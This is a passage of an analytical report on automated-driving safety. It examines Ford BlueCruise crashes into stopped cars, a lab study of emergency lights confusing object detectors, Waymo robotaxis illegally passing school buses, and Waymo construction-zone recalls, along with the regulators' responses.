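- At 2.0 seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving car 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right, probably the one that had just swerved. The Elantra stood 209 feet ahead, undetected.
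- From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, it recorded no vehicle ahead.
- At 0.4 seconds, it registered a stationary vehicle 49 feet away, with a confidence of 0.
- In the last 0.2 seconds, it requested a collision warning. Nobody knows whether the warning sounded.

The camera never registered a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from radar alone. Under the board's assumptions about hard braking on a dry road, a car at 71 mph needs about 189 feet to stop, so full braking two seconds before impact could have narrowly prevented the collision.

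Judging by this record, the cruise control would have had less than half a second to respond to the Elantra even without the 62 mph rule. Removing the rule would therefore probably not have prevented the Philadelphia crash unless Ford had also improved detection. The San Antonio crash can't be assessed in the same way because the module that should have stored the same data saved none.

### What a false alarm costs

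Ford's reason for the rule was that unnecessary sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. A hypothetical example shows how strong that reason is. Suppose a car meets one blocked lane every 100,000 miles and passes ten harmless still objects every mile, or a million in that distance. If the system mistakes one in 100,000 of those objects for a stopped vehicle, it will brake falsely ten times for every blocked lane.

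A system that judges harmless objects correctly 99.999% of the time would still be wrong about ten of every eleven times it braked. Someone who drives 10,000 highway miles a year would experience one false braking a year and one blocked lane a decade, and would reasonably conclude that the braking was faulty.

Requiring more evidence before braking reduces false alarms, but it also makes the system miss some real stopped cars. If the system gives each object a score and brakes when the score exceeds a threshold, raising the threshold rules out some stopped cars as well as harmless objects, because a stopped car sometimes gets a low score. The table continues the invented example, assuming that the scores of harmless objects and of stopped cars follow bell curves of the same width. The centres of the two curves are 5.9 standard deviations apart in a good view and 4.5 apart in a poor one, such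 as at long range in the dark.

| False alarms per harmless object | False brakings per 100,000 miles | Blocked lanes missed, good view | Blocked lanes missed, poor view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5% | 41% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 24% | 76% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 38% | 87% |

When the view is good, cutting false brakings from ten to one loses only a few more real detections, but when the view is poor, the same cut makes the system miss most blocked lanes. Ford BlueCruise goes further than any row of the table because, above the speed limit, it never brakes falsely for stationary objects and misses every blocked lane.

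Whether that choice is sensible depends on how attentive the driver is. Suppose that hitting a stopped car does 500 times as much harm as one false braking, and that the system would have to make ten false brakings for each blocked lane it caught. If the driver catches 99 of every 100 blocked lanes that the system ignores, each ignored lane does as much harm on average as five false brakings, so ignoring it is better. If the driver catches only 90 of every 100, the average harm equals 50 false brakings, and the system should brake. Ford's rule is therefore much easier to defend for the attentive driver described in its manual than for the two drivers in these crashes. The real ratio of harms is unknown, but NHTSA's closure of its Tesla braking case suggests that false brakings rarely do serious damage.

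Designers can also match the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Ford partly does this by requiring less certainty for a collision warning than for emergency braking. The warning can come earlier because a false one is only a small nuisance. In Philadelphia, the warning came too late to help even with this lower threshold.

Reducing both kinds of error requires separating the two sets of scores more widely. Better sensors would do this, and so would driving more slowly, because a slower car can wait until the object is closer and easier to identify.

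### The board's findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It attributed that failure to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to alcohol. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio. For Philadelphia it listed factors related to speed instead, including Ford's failure to connect its speed-limit function properly to BlueCruise. It is a little surprising that the NTSB did not list detection for Philadelphia, because the direct evidence of late detection comes from that car.

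Some evidence supports the emphasis on speed. The Mach-E had done well in established tests of emergency braking, but at much lower speeds. The American programmes tested braking for a stopped car at 25 mph, and Euro NCAP tested it at up to about 50 mph. The NTSB concluded that the system would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact if the Philadelphia car had been travelling at 45 mph. Ford's speed-limit function could have slowed the car, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow 20 mph above the limit.

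The board issued six new recommendations:

- The Department of Transportation should publish guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what a system can handle.
- NHTSA should require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.
- NHTSA should require these cars to record how the automation was behaving.
- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short glances and can tell a phone from the road.
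- Ford should make the same improvements to its own driver monitoring.
- Ford should keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter limits on speeding.

None of these is a direct request for Ford to improve its detection of stationary vehicles. A 2024 federal rule for the whole industry will require most new cars from September 2029 to be able to avoid a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including in the dark. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the rule doesn't specify how much they must reduce the impact.

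Braking could save lives even when it starts too late to prevent a crash. The NTSB considered a car traveling at 74 mph that begins full braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The car would still hit the stopped vehicle, but at about 39 mph. According to a crash study the NTSB cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

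Ford spokesperson Amy Mast said that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", ArcaMax reported. This is consistent with the board's findings about the sensors. The system worked as Ford had designed it, so the failure was a functional insufficiency. Ford representatives had told investigators that they would not expect current combined radar and camera systems to have high enough confidence to brake in such conditions. The company also pointed out that alcohol was involved in one of the crashes and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to a news report by David Shepardson.

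Ford had updated BlueCruise since the crashes, but NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the two collisions would have happened even with the newer version. CBT News reported this as a board conclusion. It is not among the twenty formal findings in the final report, and the report does not describe a test of the newer version in the same conditions. The claim is plausible given what Ford said about current sensors, but there is little published evidence for it.

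Homendy also questioned what drivers gain from such systems. Her opening statement, published by the NTSB, cited research by the American, insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that rear-end crashes fell by 50% in cars with both collision warning and automatic braking. Those functions prevent many crashes despite their strict thresholds. A 2024 IIHS study found no further reduction from adding Level 2 automation to cars that already had crash-avoidance functions. That study covered Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019, so it is weak evidence about BlueCruise. Homendy told the hearing that people using automated systems are much more likely than other drivers to look at phones or screens, according to the Associated Press's *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026).

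### Emergency lights and object detectors

Crash investigators can rarely isolate one cause, because darkness, speed, an unusual obstacle and an inattentive driver tend to occur together. Laboratory experiments can change one factor at a time. The Tesla crashes prompted researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, the University of California, Irvine, and the technology company Fujitsu to run such experiments on flashing emergency lights.

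In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) fitted red and blue emergency lights to a white Honda Civic. They filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and then 15 seconds with them on. They ran each frame through four widely used object detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet). A detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the object a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software that uses the detector normally discards objects that score below a set threshold.

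The detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with the lights on, falling below 0.4 in some frames for YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN. In one pair of images, SSD's score dropped from 0.98 to 0.03. The car, camera and position were the same throughout, so the lights are the only likely explanation.

The proposed mechanism is glare inside the lens. Each flash scatters light across the image and changes the pattern of bright and dark areas on the car. The detectors learned from ordinary photographs, in which cars seldom look like that. The score rises and falls with the flashes, so a detector can lose the car and find it again many times. The problem occurred mainly in the dark, when the flashes are much brighter than anything else in view.

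The team repeated the work with footage from other devices, including a second Level 2 car whose maker they did not name, five dashboard cameras with driver-assistance functions, and a smartphone. They tried 14 flashing patterns. The fluctuation appeared across different cameras and detectors, so a fault in one product is an unlikely cause. Adding software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not solve the problem.

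Existing methods for removing glare made images look better but barely improved detection, and they were too slow for driving. The researchers built a system that cleans the image and passes it to a detector retrained on emergency vehicles, while the original detector still runs on the original image. For two of the detectors, this raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33. The system processed 30 to 50 frames per second, fast enough for live use. No suitable collection of emergency vehicle images existed, so the team assembled more than 40,000. This shortage is an example of how rare types of scenes get left out of training data.

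The main limitation is that Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detection software, so they tested Tesla's camera with publicly available detectors, all trained on a general collection of everyday photographs. A carmaker's detector was probably trained on far more images of roads at night, and it may combine many frames or several sensors. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not match the technical causes of the Tesla crashes.

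A little evidence comes from outside the laboratory. When the researchers reported their results to NHTSA, the agency said it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances, but it did not name them. Tesla's 2021 update to improve the detection of emergency lights in the dark also suggests that the company saw room for improvement, although detecting the lights is a different task from detecting the car beneath them.

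Flashing lights could also make it harder to choose a detection threshold. If a detector's confidence in a real car drops to 0.4 with each flash, a designer could lower the threshold to 0.3 so that the car is still detected, but the detector would then pick up more harmless objects in other scenes. Retraining on the rare scene avoids this problem because the threshold can stay where it is.

### What NHTSA is still asking

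NHTSA opened its BlueCruise investigation on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed the main Autopilot case. It upgraded the BlueCruise investigation in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, EA25001, which covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-E cars. Investigators found two more crashes in which a Mach-E with BlueCruise hit something stationary or slow in its lane, and two similar crashes in Ford models with a simpler, hands-on system.

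Four Mach-E crashes are too few to estimate a failure rate, and there may have been more. Ford's cars did not automatically send the company an alert when an airbag went off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

Reports from drivers who avoided a crash may be more informative. NHTSA collected 2,004 non-crash reports about Ford's Level 2 systems, which are in about 2.5 million vehicles. The reports cover various problems, but the agency saw a trend of complaints that the cruise control had not reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle ahead. Many of these drivers had expected the car to slow down and had to brake hard themselves. Their reports indicate that this failure to react is considerably more common than the crashes.

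The speed cut-off in production cars is not in dispute, because Ford explained it to both agencies. The NTSB's data and its test with a phone also show that the driver monitoring could miss distraction. The record of one crash shows late detection, and NHTSA considers darkness a likely factor in several crashes. The effect of flashing lights on detection has been measured only with laboratory detectors. It might matter for Ford too, because the Honda's hazard lights were probably flashing in San Antonio, but hazard lights are much weaker than a police car's lights.

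In June 2025, NHTSA asked Ford for data that could help separate these causes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) covers how the system's performance changes with closing speed, ambient light, lit tail lights, flashing hazard lights and the obstacle's position. The agency also asked for the engineering reasons for the speed threshold, any alternatives Ford had considered, and the total mileage driven with BlueCruise on, which would give a rough measure of exposure.

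When the NTSB presented its findings on 31 March 2026, NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending and said it would review the recommendations, according to Shepardson. The agency's 18-month target for the engineering analysis passed in July 2026, and it appears not to have announced a recall or a decision to close the analysis since.

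## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that was letting children off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children, and drove away along the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes earlier similar incidents as likely, given that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

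These scenes are unusually easy to define because the law defines them. Every US state requires cars in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road without a median, as Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. A robotaxi has no supervising driver to share the blame, so every illegal pass is a failure of Waymo's own operation.

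### How a software update caused the behaviour

Waymo's first explanation was that the Atlanta car had approached from an angle at which the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to a Reuters report quoted by The Autopian. The recall that Waymo filed in December 2025 gave a different cause for the wider problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's account, which runs as follows:

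1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the school bus.
2. While it was yielding, the software predicted what the vehicles around it intended to do.
3. From those predictions, it sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. An existing feature, meant to keep robotaxis from holding up public buses and school buses, then made the car move on.
5. The car drove past while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

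Only the error in step 3 was new. The feature in step 4 had been in earlier versions of the software without causing this behaviour. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it began to wrongly classify the car as blocking buses that were not about to move.

The software had therefore ranked two goals in the wrong order all along, putting "get out of the way" above "stay put for a school bus". That did no visible harm as long as the car hardly ever believed it was in the way. The chance that a waiting car drives on is roughly

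P(software judges that it is in the way) × P(car moves, given that judgement)

Suppose the second probability is 0.9 in every release. If an update raises the first probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, illegal passes become a thousand times as common, even though nobody changed the feature that moves the car. Engineers call this a regression, meaning an update breaks something that used to work. This kind of regression is hard to catch by testing one part at a time, because the feature still does what its designers intended.

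Waymo's fix reversed the ranking, so waiting for the bus now takes priority over moving out of the way. This is more robust than restoring the old prediction method, because it should also protect against prediction errors that later updates introduce.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
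| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 25 September | First of twelve citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in illegal passes find the cause |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet in stages |
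| 14 November | Last of the twelve linked citations |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo filed the recall after every affected car already had the new software, so the filing put the defect on the public record but did not change how the cars drove. On 24 November, NHTSA had asked the company whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

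### What the bus cameras recorded

Most of the public evidence comes from one school district in Austin, Texas, which put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) describes the camera program, which is meant to catch human drivers. The camera company's software flags possible violations, its staff filter the clips, and district police review the remaining clips and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner.

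Austin's school district discovered the Waymo violations only when news of the Atlanta incident prompted it to review its footage, its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The violations had been happening for weeks in clear view of bus drivers, but no driver had reported a Waymo to the district police. A driver who sees one car pass has no reason to suspect a pattern, and cars in Austin often pass stopped school buses illegally.

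Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November. Their letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one video, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, but Waymo refused.

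Five of the 19 passes came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district took this as proof that the updates did not work. However, the last of the 19 videos is from 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the fix did not reach the last cars until 17 November. All five passes may have involved cars still running the old software. If so, Waymo's assurance was premature, but the passes do not show that the updates failed.

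The other fourteen are harder to reconcile with Waymo's account. The company linked only twelve citations to the prediction fault, and the recall report does not list the cities where they occurred. Even if all twelve were in Austin, at least seven of the district's 19 passes would remain unexplained. Some violations may predate the faulty software. The Austin videos begin on 19 August, a day before the release, and Atlanta's schools told Blad they had recorded nine Waymo violations since May 2025.

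Koopman objected in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car neither stops nor visibly slows down, whereas Waymo's account concerns cars that were already yielding. Austin's transport director told Ekbatani that the cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. A car that never slows may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, and that perception error would need a different repair.

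### Violations after the repair

Waymo robotaxis kept passing stopped school buses after 17 November, when none should still have had the old software. Austin had issued its twentieth citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Pickford's department told FOX 7 Austin about four more passes between 11 December and 12 January, as reported in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

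That makes five incidents in about eight weeks, some of them holidays, compared with 19 in the previous twelve and a half. The weekly rate fell by roughly half, which fits Waymo's statement that it had seen "material improvement", but also fits the update having removed one cause and left others. With numbers this small, chance could explain part of the drop.

In early December, the district lent Waymo its car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours, and the district's staff did whatever the company asked. The transport director told Ekbatani that Waymo had another two or three violations after the tests.

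Waymo described the session as a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions", so it was probably not meant to prove that the repair worked. The filming of lights on seven models of bus suggests that Waymo did not think the problem lay entirely in prediction. A car park lacks most of what surrounds a real bus stop, including other drivers who ignore the signals.

### A remote assistant's mistake

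One of the later passes was unrelated to the fault in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo was approaching from the opposite direction on the undivided road.

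- The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.
- Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
- The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
- A fourth car passed, in the lane next to the Waymo.
- An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
- The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

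Nobody was hurt. The software had acted correctly but with low confidence, and the human assistant who was there to resolve the uncertainty gave the wrong answer. The board has not published what the assistant could see, how long the assistant looked, or whether the traffic passing the bus influenced the answer.

In the Tesla and Ford crashes, human backup failed because the drivers had stopped paying attention to the road. A remote assistant, by contrast, is prompted to look when the car sends a question. But the assistant depends on what the car transmits, so a view that makes the bus's signals hard for the software to read may make them hard for a person to read too. If so, the software and the assistant are likely to make errors in the same scenes.

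When an assistant wrongly answers "yes", the car is briefly delayed, but a wrong "no" sends it past children. Suppose the fleet asks this question at 500 genuine bus stops a week and assistants answer correctly 99% of the time. Five cars a week would then drive on after stopping correctly. Asking can only make things worse when the car has already stopped for a real school bus. The question is useful in other cases, such as a parked bus with its signals off, where the car would otherwise block the road indefinitely.

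Waymo could require stronger evidence for "no" than for "yes", for example by asking a second assistant to confirm each "no". If the two assistants erred independently, a 1% error rate would fall to 0.01%, but their errors would not be independent if both were looking at the same poor image.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, required Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. The NTSB opened an inquiry into the Austin incidents on 23 January 2026 and appears not to have determined a probable cause yet. It has since added another case of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, on 25 March, to the inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

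### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The query replaces PE25013 and covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair.

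Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the repair, but the rate may still have fallen, because the period after the repair is much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks have passed since. If 20 incidents had happened in the nine weeks and 25 in the 35, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) found in the agency's filing that the real numbers are confidential. In Austin's public count, most passes came before the repair, so many of the later ones that NHTSA knows of probably come from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

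Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". The pass on 25 March does not contradict this. If the claim is right, it is fairly strong evidence of progress. At the rate Austin recorded just after the repair, that district alone would have issued about twelve citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the opening of the query. If Waymo still drives past buses with cameras as often as it did then, it would be very unlikely to receive none by chance.

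Citations are an incomplete measure of illegal passes because they depend on a camera or a police officer, and many passes elsewhere may go uncited. Waymo's cars also carry cameras, and the company's field monitoring detected the event of 22 September. A count of all illegal passes in Waymo's records, including those that drew no citation, would be a better measure.

### Do human drivers do worse?

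Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the cars in January 2026, saying that they handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and that he was confident they outperformed human drivers, as Blad reported. Human drivers set a low standard, with 42 million illegal passes a year nationwide according to a survey-based estimate. In Austin alone, 8,000 drivers illegally passed a stopped bus between mid-August and 10 February, according to School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*. Waymo's 24 violations by mid-January were about one in 300 of the district's total.

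But Waymo also had very few cars in Austin. Koopman put its local fleet at 200, which gives 12 violations per 100 cars, and estimated that human drivers had about one per 100. His comparison doesn't account for how much each car drives. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and 2,000 vehicles imply that each Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week, perhaps four times as much as a typical private car. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from twelvefold to threefold. The remaining gap could reflect worse driving or more time on city streets when school buses run.

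A proper comparison would divide illegal passes by encounters with stopped buses. Peña's "thousands" allows a rough estimate for Waymo. If it means 3,000 encounters a week and Austin has a fifteenth of the fleet, the cars there met about 200 stopped buses a week in the autumn and illegally passed an average of 1.5, a failure rate a little under 1%. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for human drivers. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, so the agency may now have the exposure figure it lacked for Tesla.

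Pickford gave FOX 7 Austin a different argument, that people learn. About 98% of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if one driver in 100 were cited each semester purely at random, more than 99% of those drivers would avoid a second citation even if they learned nothing from the fine. The evidence that cameras deter people is also doubtful. The transport director told Ekbatani that yearly violations had fallen from at least 10,000 to a little over 7,000, but there were 8,000 by 10 February, and at that rate the full school year would be back above 10,000.

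Pickford's point still has some merit. The 200 cars share their software and learn as one driver, so their 24 citations can be treated as one driver's record.

### What an average injury record can show

When CBS News asked about the investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall record. The company says its cars have a fifth as many injury-related crashes as human drivers, and a twelfth as many that injure pedestrians. Like Tesla's safety claims, both figures could be correct even if the cars perform poorly in one kind of scene.

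Suppose that human drivers cause 0.1% of their pedestrian injuries at stopped school buses, and that Waymo is ten times as dangerous as they are in that scene and twelve times safer everywhere else. Its overall rate, as a share of the human rate, is then

0.999 × 1/12 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.093

Waymo could truthfully report an average pedestrian injury rate almost eleven times lower than that of human drivers even if its cars were ten times worse than human drivers around school buses. The average also combines miles driven on different software versions. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, before the faulty release existed, and Koopman points out that miles driven on older software are poor evidence about the current version.

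The absence of collisions also proves little. According to NHTSA, other vehicles killed 36 children near school buses in the ten years to 2023. With 42 million illegal passes a year, that is about one death for every 12 million passes. Even if a pass by a Waymo were a hundred times as dangerous as one by a human driver, the chance of a death in 50 passes would be less than 1 in 2,000. In Waymo's favor, this also means that the few dozen known passes carried only a small risk of killing anyone.

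Waymo argued in the recall report that its sensors remained fully able to detect people while a car drove past a bus. A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows that fast detection can make a crash much milder without preventing it. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. By Waymo's account, the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and she had minor injuries. A school bus hides a child who steps out from in front of it in the same way, which is why the law requires cars to stop rather than just be ready to brake.

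An average does help in deciding whether a city is better off with the robotaxis than without them. If Waymo had stopped for eight hours a day, as Austin wanted, people would have made some of those trips in human-driven cars. If Waymo's figures hold for those hours and streets, the suspension could have caused more injuries than it prevented.

That argument works only if the choice is between full service and none. Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation, and should avoid situations where it is not. No driver could meet this standard in every conceivable scene, since every driver, human or not, is worse than average at something. Koopman applies it to clear-cut cases that an ordinary driver can handle, and a bus with flashing lights is among the clearest. He suggested that Waymo could treat every stopped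 school bus as if it were loading, or avoid scheduled stops at the times when buses use them. School districts publish those times, and since 2016 Austin has had an app that tracks its buses.

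## Robotaxis at closed roads, emergency scenes and police hand signals

Firefighters, road crews and police officers can change the traffic rules on a street within minutes, often with only cones, flares or a raised hand. Robotaxis have had trouble with such scenes for years. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department logged cases of robotaxis obstructing its crews, and that August a car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. Cruise later lost its permits to offer rides and to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly, but the immediate cause was a separate crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

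### NHTSA's letter to the industry

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to driverless car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a functional insufficiency and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

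A large fleet regularly encounters emergency scenes, even though any one car seldom does. Morrison is therefore right about fleets, even if such scenes are still a tiny share of the software's training data.

The letter contains no incident count or measure of exposure. It names no company and sets no performance standard, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Other reports show that more than one developer has the problem. In late May, a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building, according to local media cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, issued a software recall because its cars could drive into heavy smoke at a fire scene, according to the newsletter post *Mid-Summer News*.

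Morrison's pattern probably contains at least two failure clusters, because some of the errors are opposites. Cars that enter fire scenes fail to stop, while those that block ambulances have often stopped when they should have moved. A rule such as "stop when unsure" would reduce the first error and increase the second. Waymo faced the same conflict at school buses, where a feature meant to clear the way sent cars past children. Testing whether a repair worked would therefore require counting the two errors separately.

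Morrison promised meetings with developers by the end of July. The following week he still expected them "in the coming weeks", according to Transport Topics (2026). No public account of their results seems to have appeared since. NHTSA was already developing national competency standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, and *Mid-Summer News* gives 2028 as the target for driving tests based on them. Texas acted sooner, announcing rules in June that will require robotaxi operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

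### Closed freeways

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025 (Knutsson, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the company had prepared by driving millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, and had agreed protocols with the California Highway Patrol. Five months after the launch, its cars started driving into roadworks.

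| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A Waymo in Phoenix drives past a ramp closure sign into planned roadworks |
| 19 April | Five more such events in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | A Waymo safety committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until the company has improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
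| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software and starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo releases another update |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 18 November | Waymo halts freeway driving nationwide, after a ban in California |
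| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall |

The first recall, 26E035, covered 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo left the cause field blank, but wrote in its description of the defect that the cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Both faults can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the planning software weighs each danger by its probability. It will then steer into a closed lane to get away from a possible hazard whenever

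P(lane is closed) × penalty for entering a closed lane < P(hazard) × penalty for hitting the hazard

Suppose the right-hand side is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the software is 90% sure that the lane is closed but the penalty for entering it is only 15, the left-hand side is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 and the car enters the lane. If the penalty is 100 but the software is only 10% sure, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the car also enters. The penalty is too low in the first case, while the software has failed to recognise the closure in the second. Waymo has not published how its planner makes this choice, so the inequality is only a sketch, but it shows why a repair might need to address both faults.

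The June repair addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it might already be inside a construction zone, which limits the harm if the other two changes fail. Waymo added better information about planned closures and more help from remote assistants.

Twelve of the 13 events in the filing happened on two days, as one would expect when many cars running the same software encounter similar closures. The seven Bay Area cars may have passed the same line of cones. The 13 events are therefore much weaker evidence about how the cars handle closures in general than 13 events at unrelated sites would be.

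### Did the June repair hold?

Waymo listed 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The failure rate per closure could still have fallen considerably, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and its fleet had grown by the autumn. No one has published how many closures the cars passed in either period. Published accounts of the second recall mention no incidents between the end of June and 1 October. The repair may have worked well for those three months, or the company's count may only start in October.

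The update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three cars entered closed lanes three days later. The earlier rate of eight incidents in 37 days implies fewer than one in three days, so the update did not solve the problem. It may still have helped a little, since all three entries happened on one day and may have involved a single closure.

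Wilkins also describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, linking to the recall report. If Waymo itself described the defect that way, the company found much the same weaknesses in November that it had set out to repair in June.

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman complains that by June Waymo had tried three quick fixes, for floods, school buses and roadworks, and had further incidents after each. Koopman thinks a company that put safety first would have stood down to investigate after the first Phoenix event, rather than waiting until five more occurred a week later. One event is normally weak evidence of a pattern, but it is stronger evidence when thousands of cars share the same software.

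The closures also took different forms. In April the cars missed closure signs on ramps, and the company improved its handling of closures. In May they drove between cones. The day after the three entries in November, a Waymo in California came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Defining the scene class as "freeway that someone has temporarily closed" would cover all three cases, while "freeway with cones" would leave out the roadblock.

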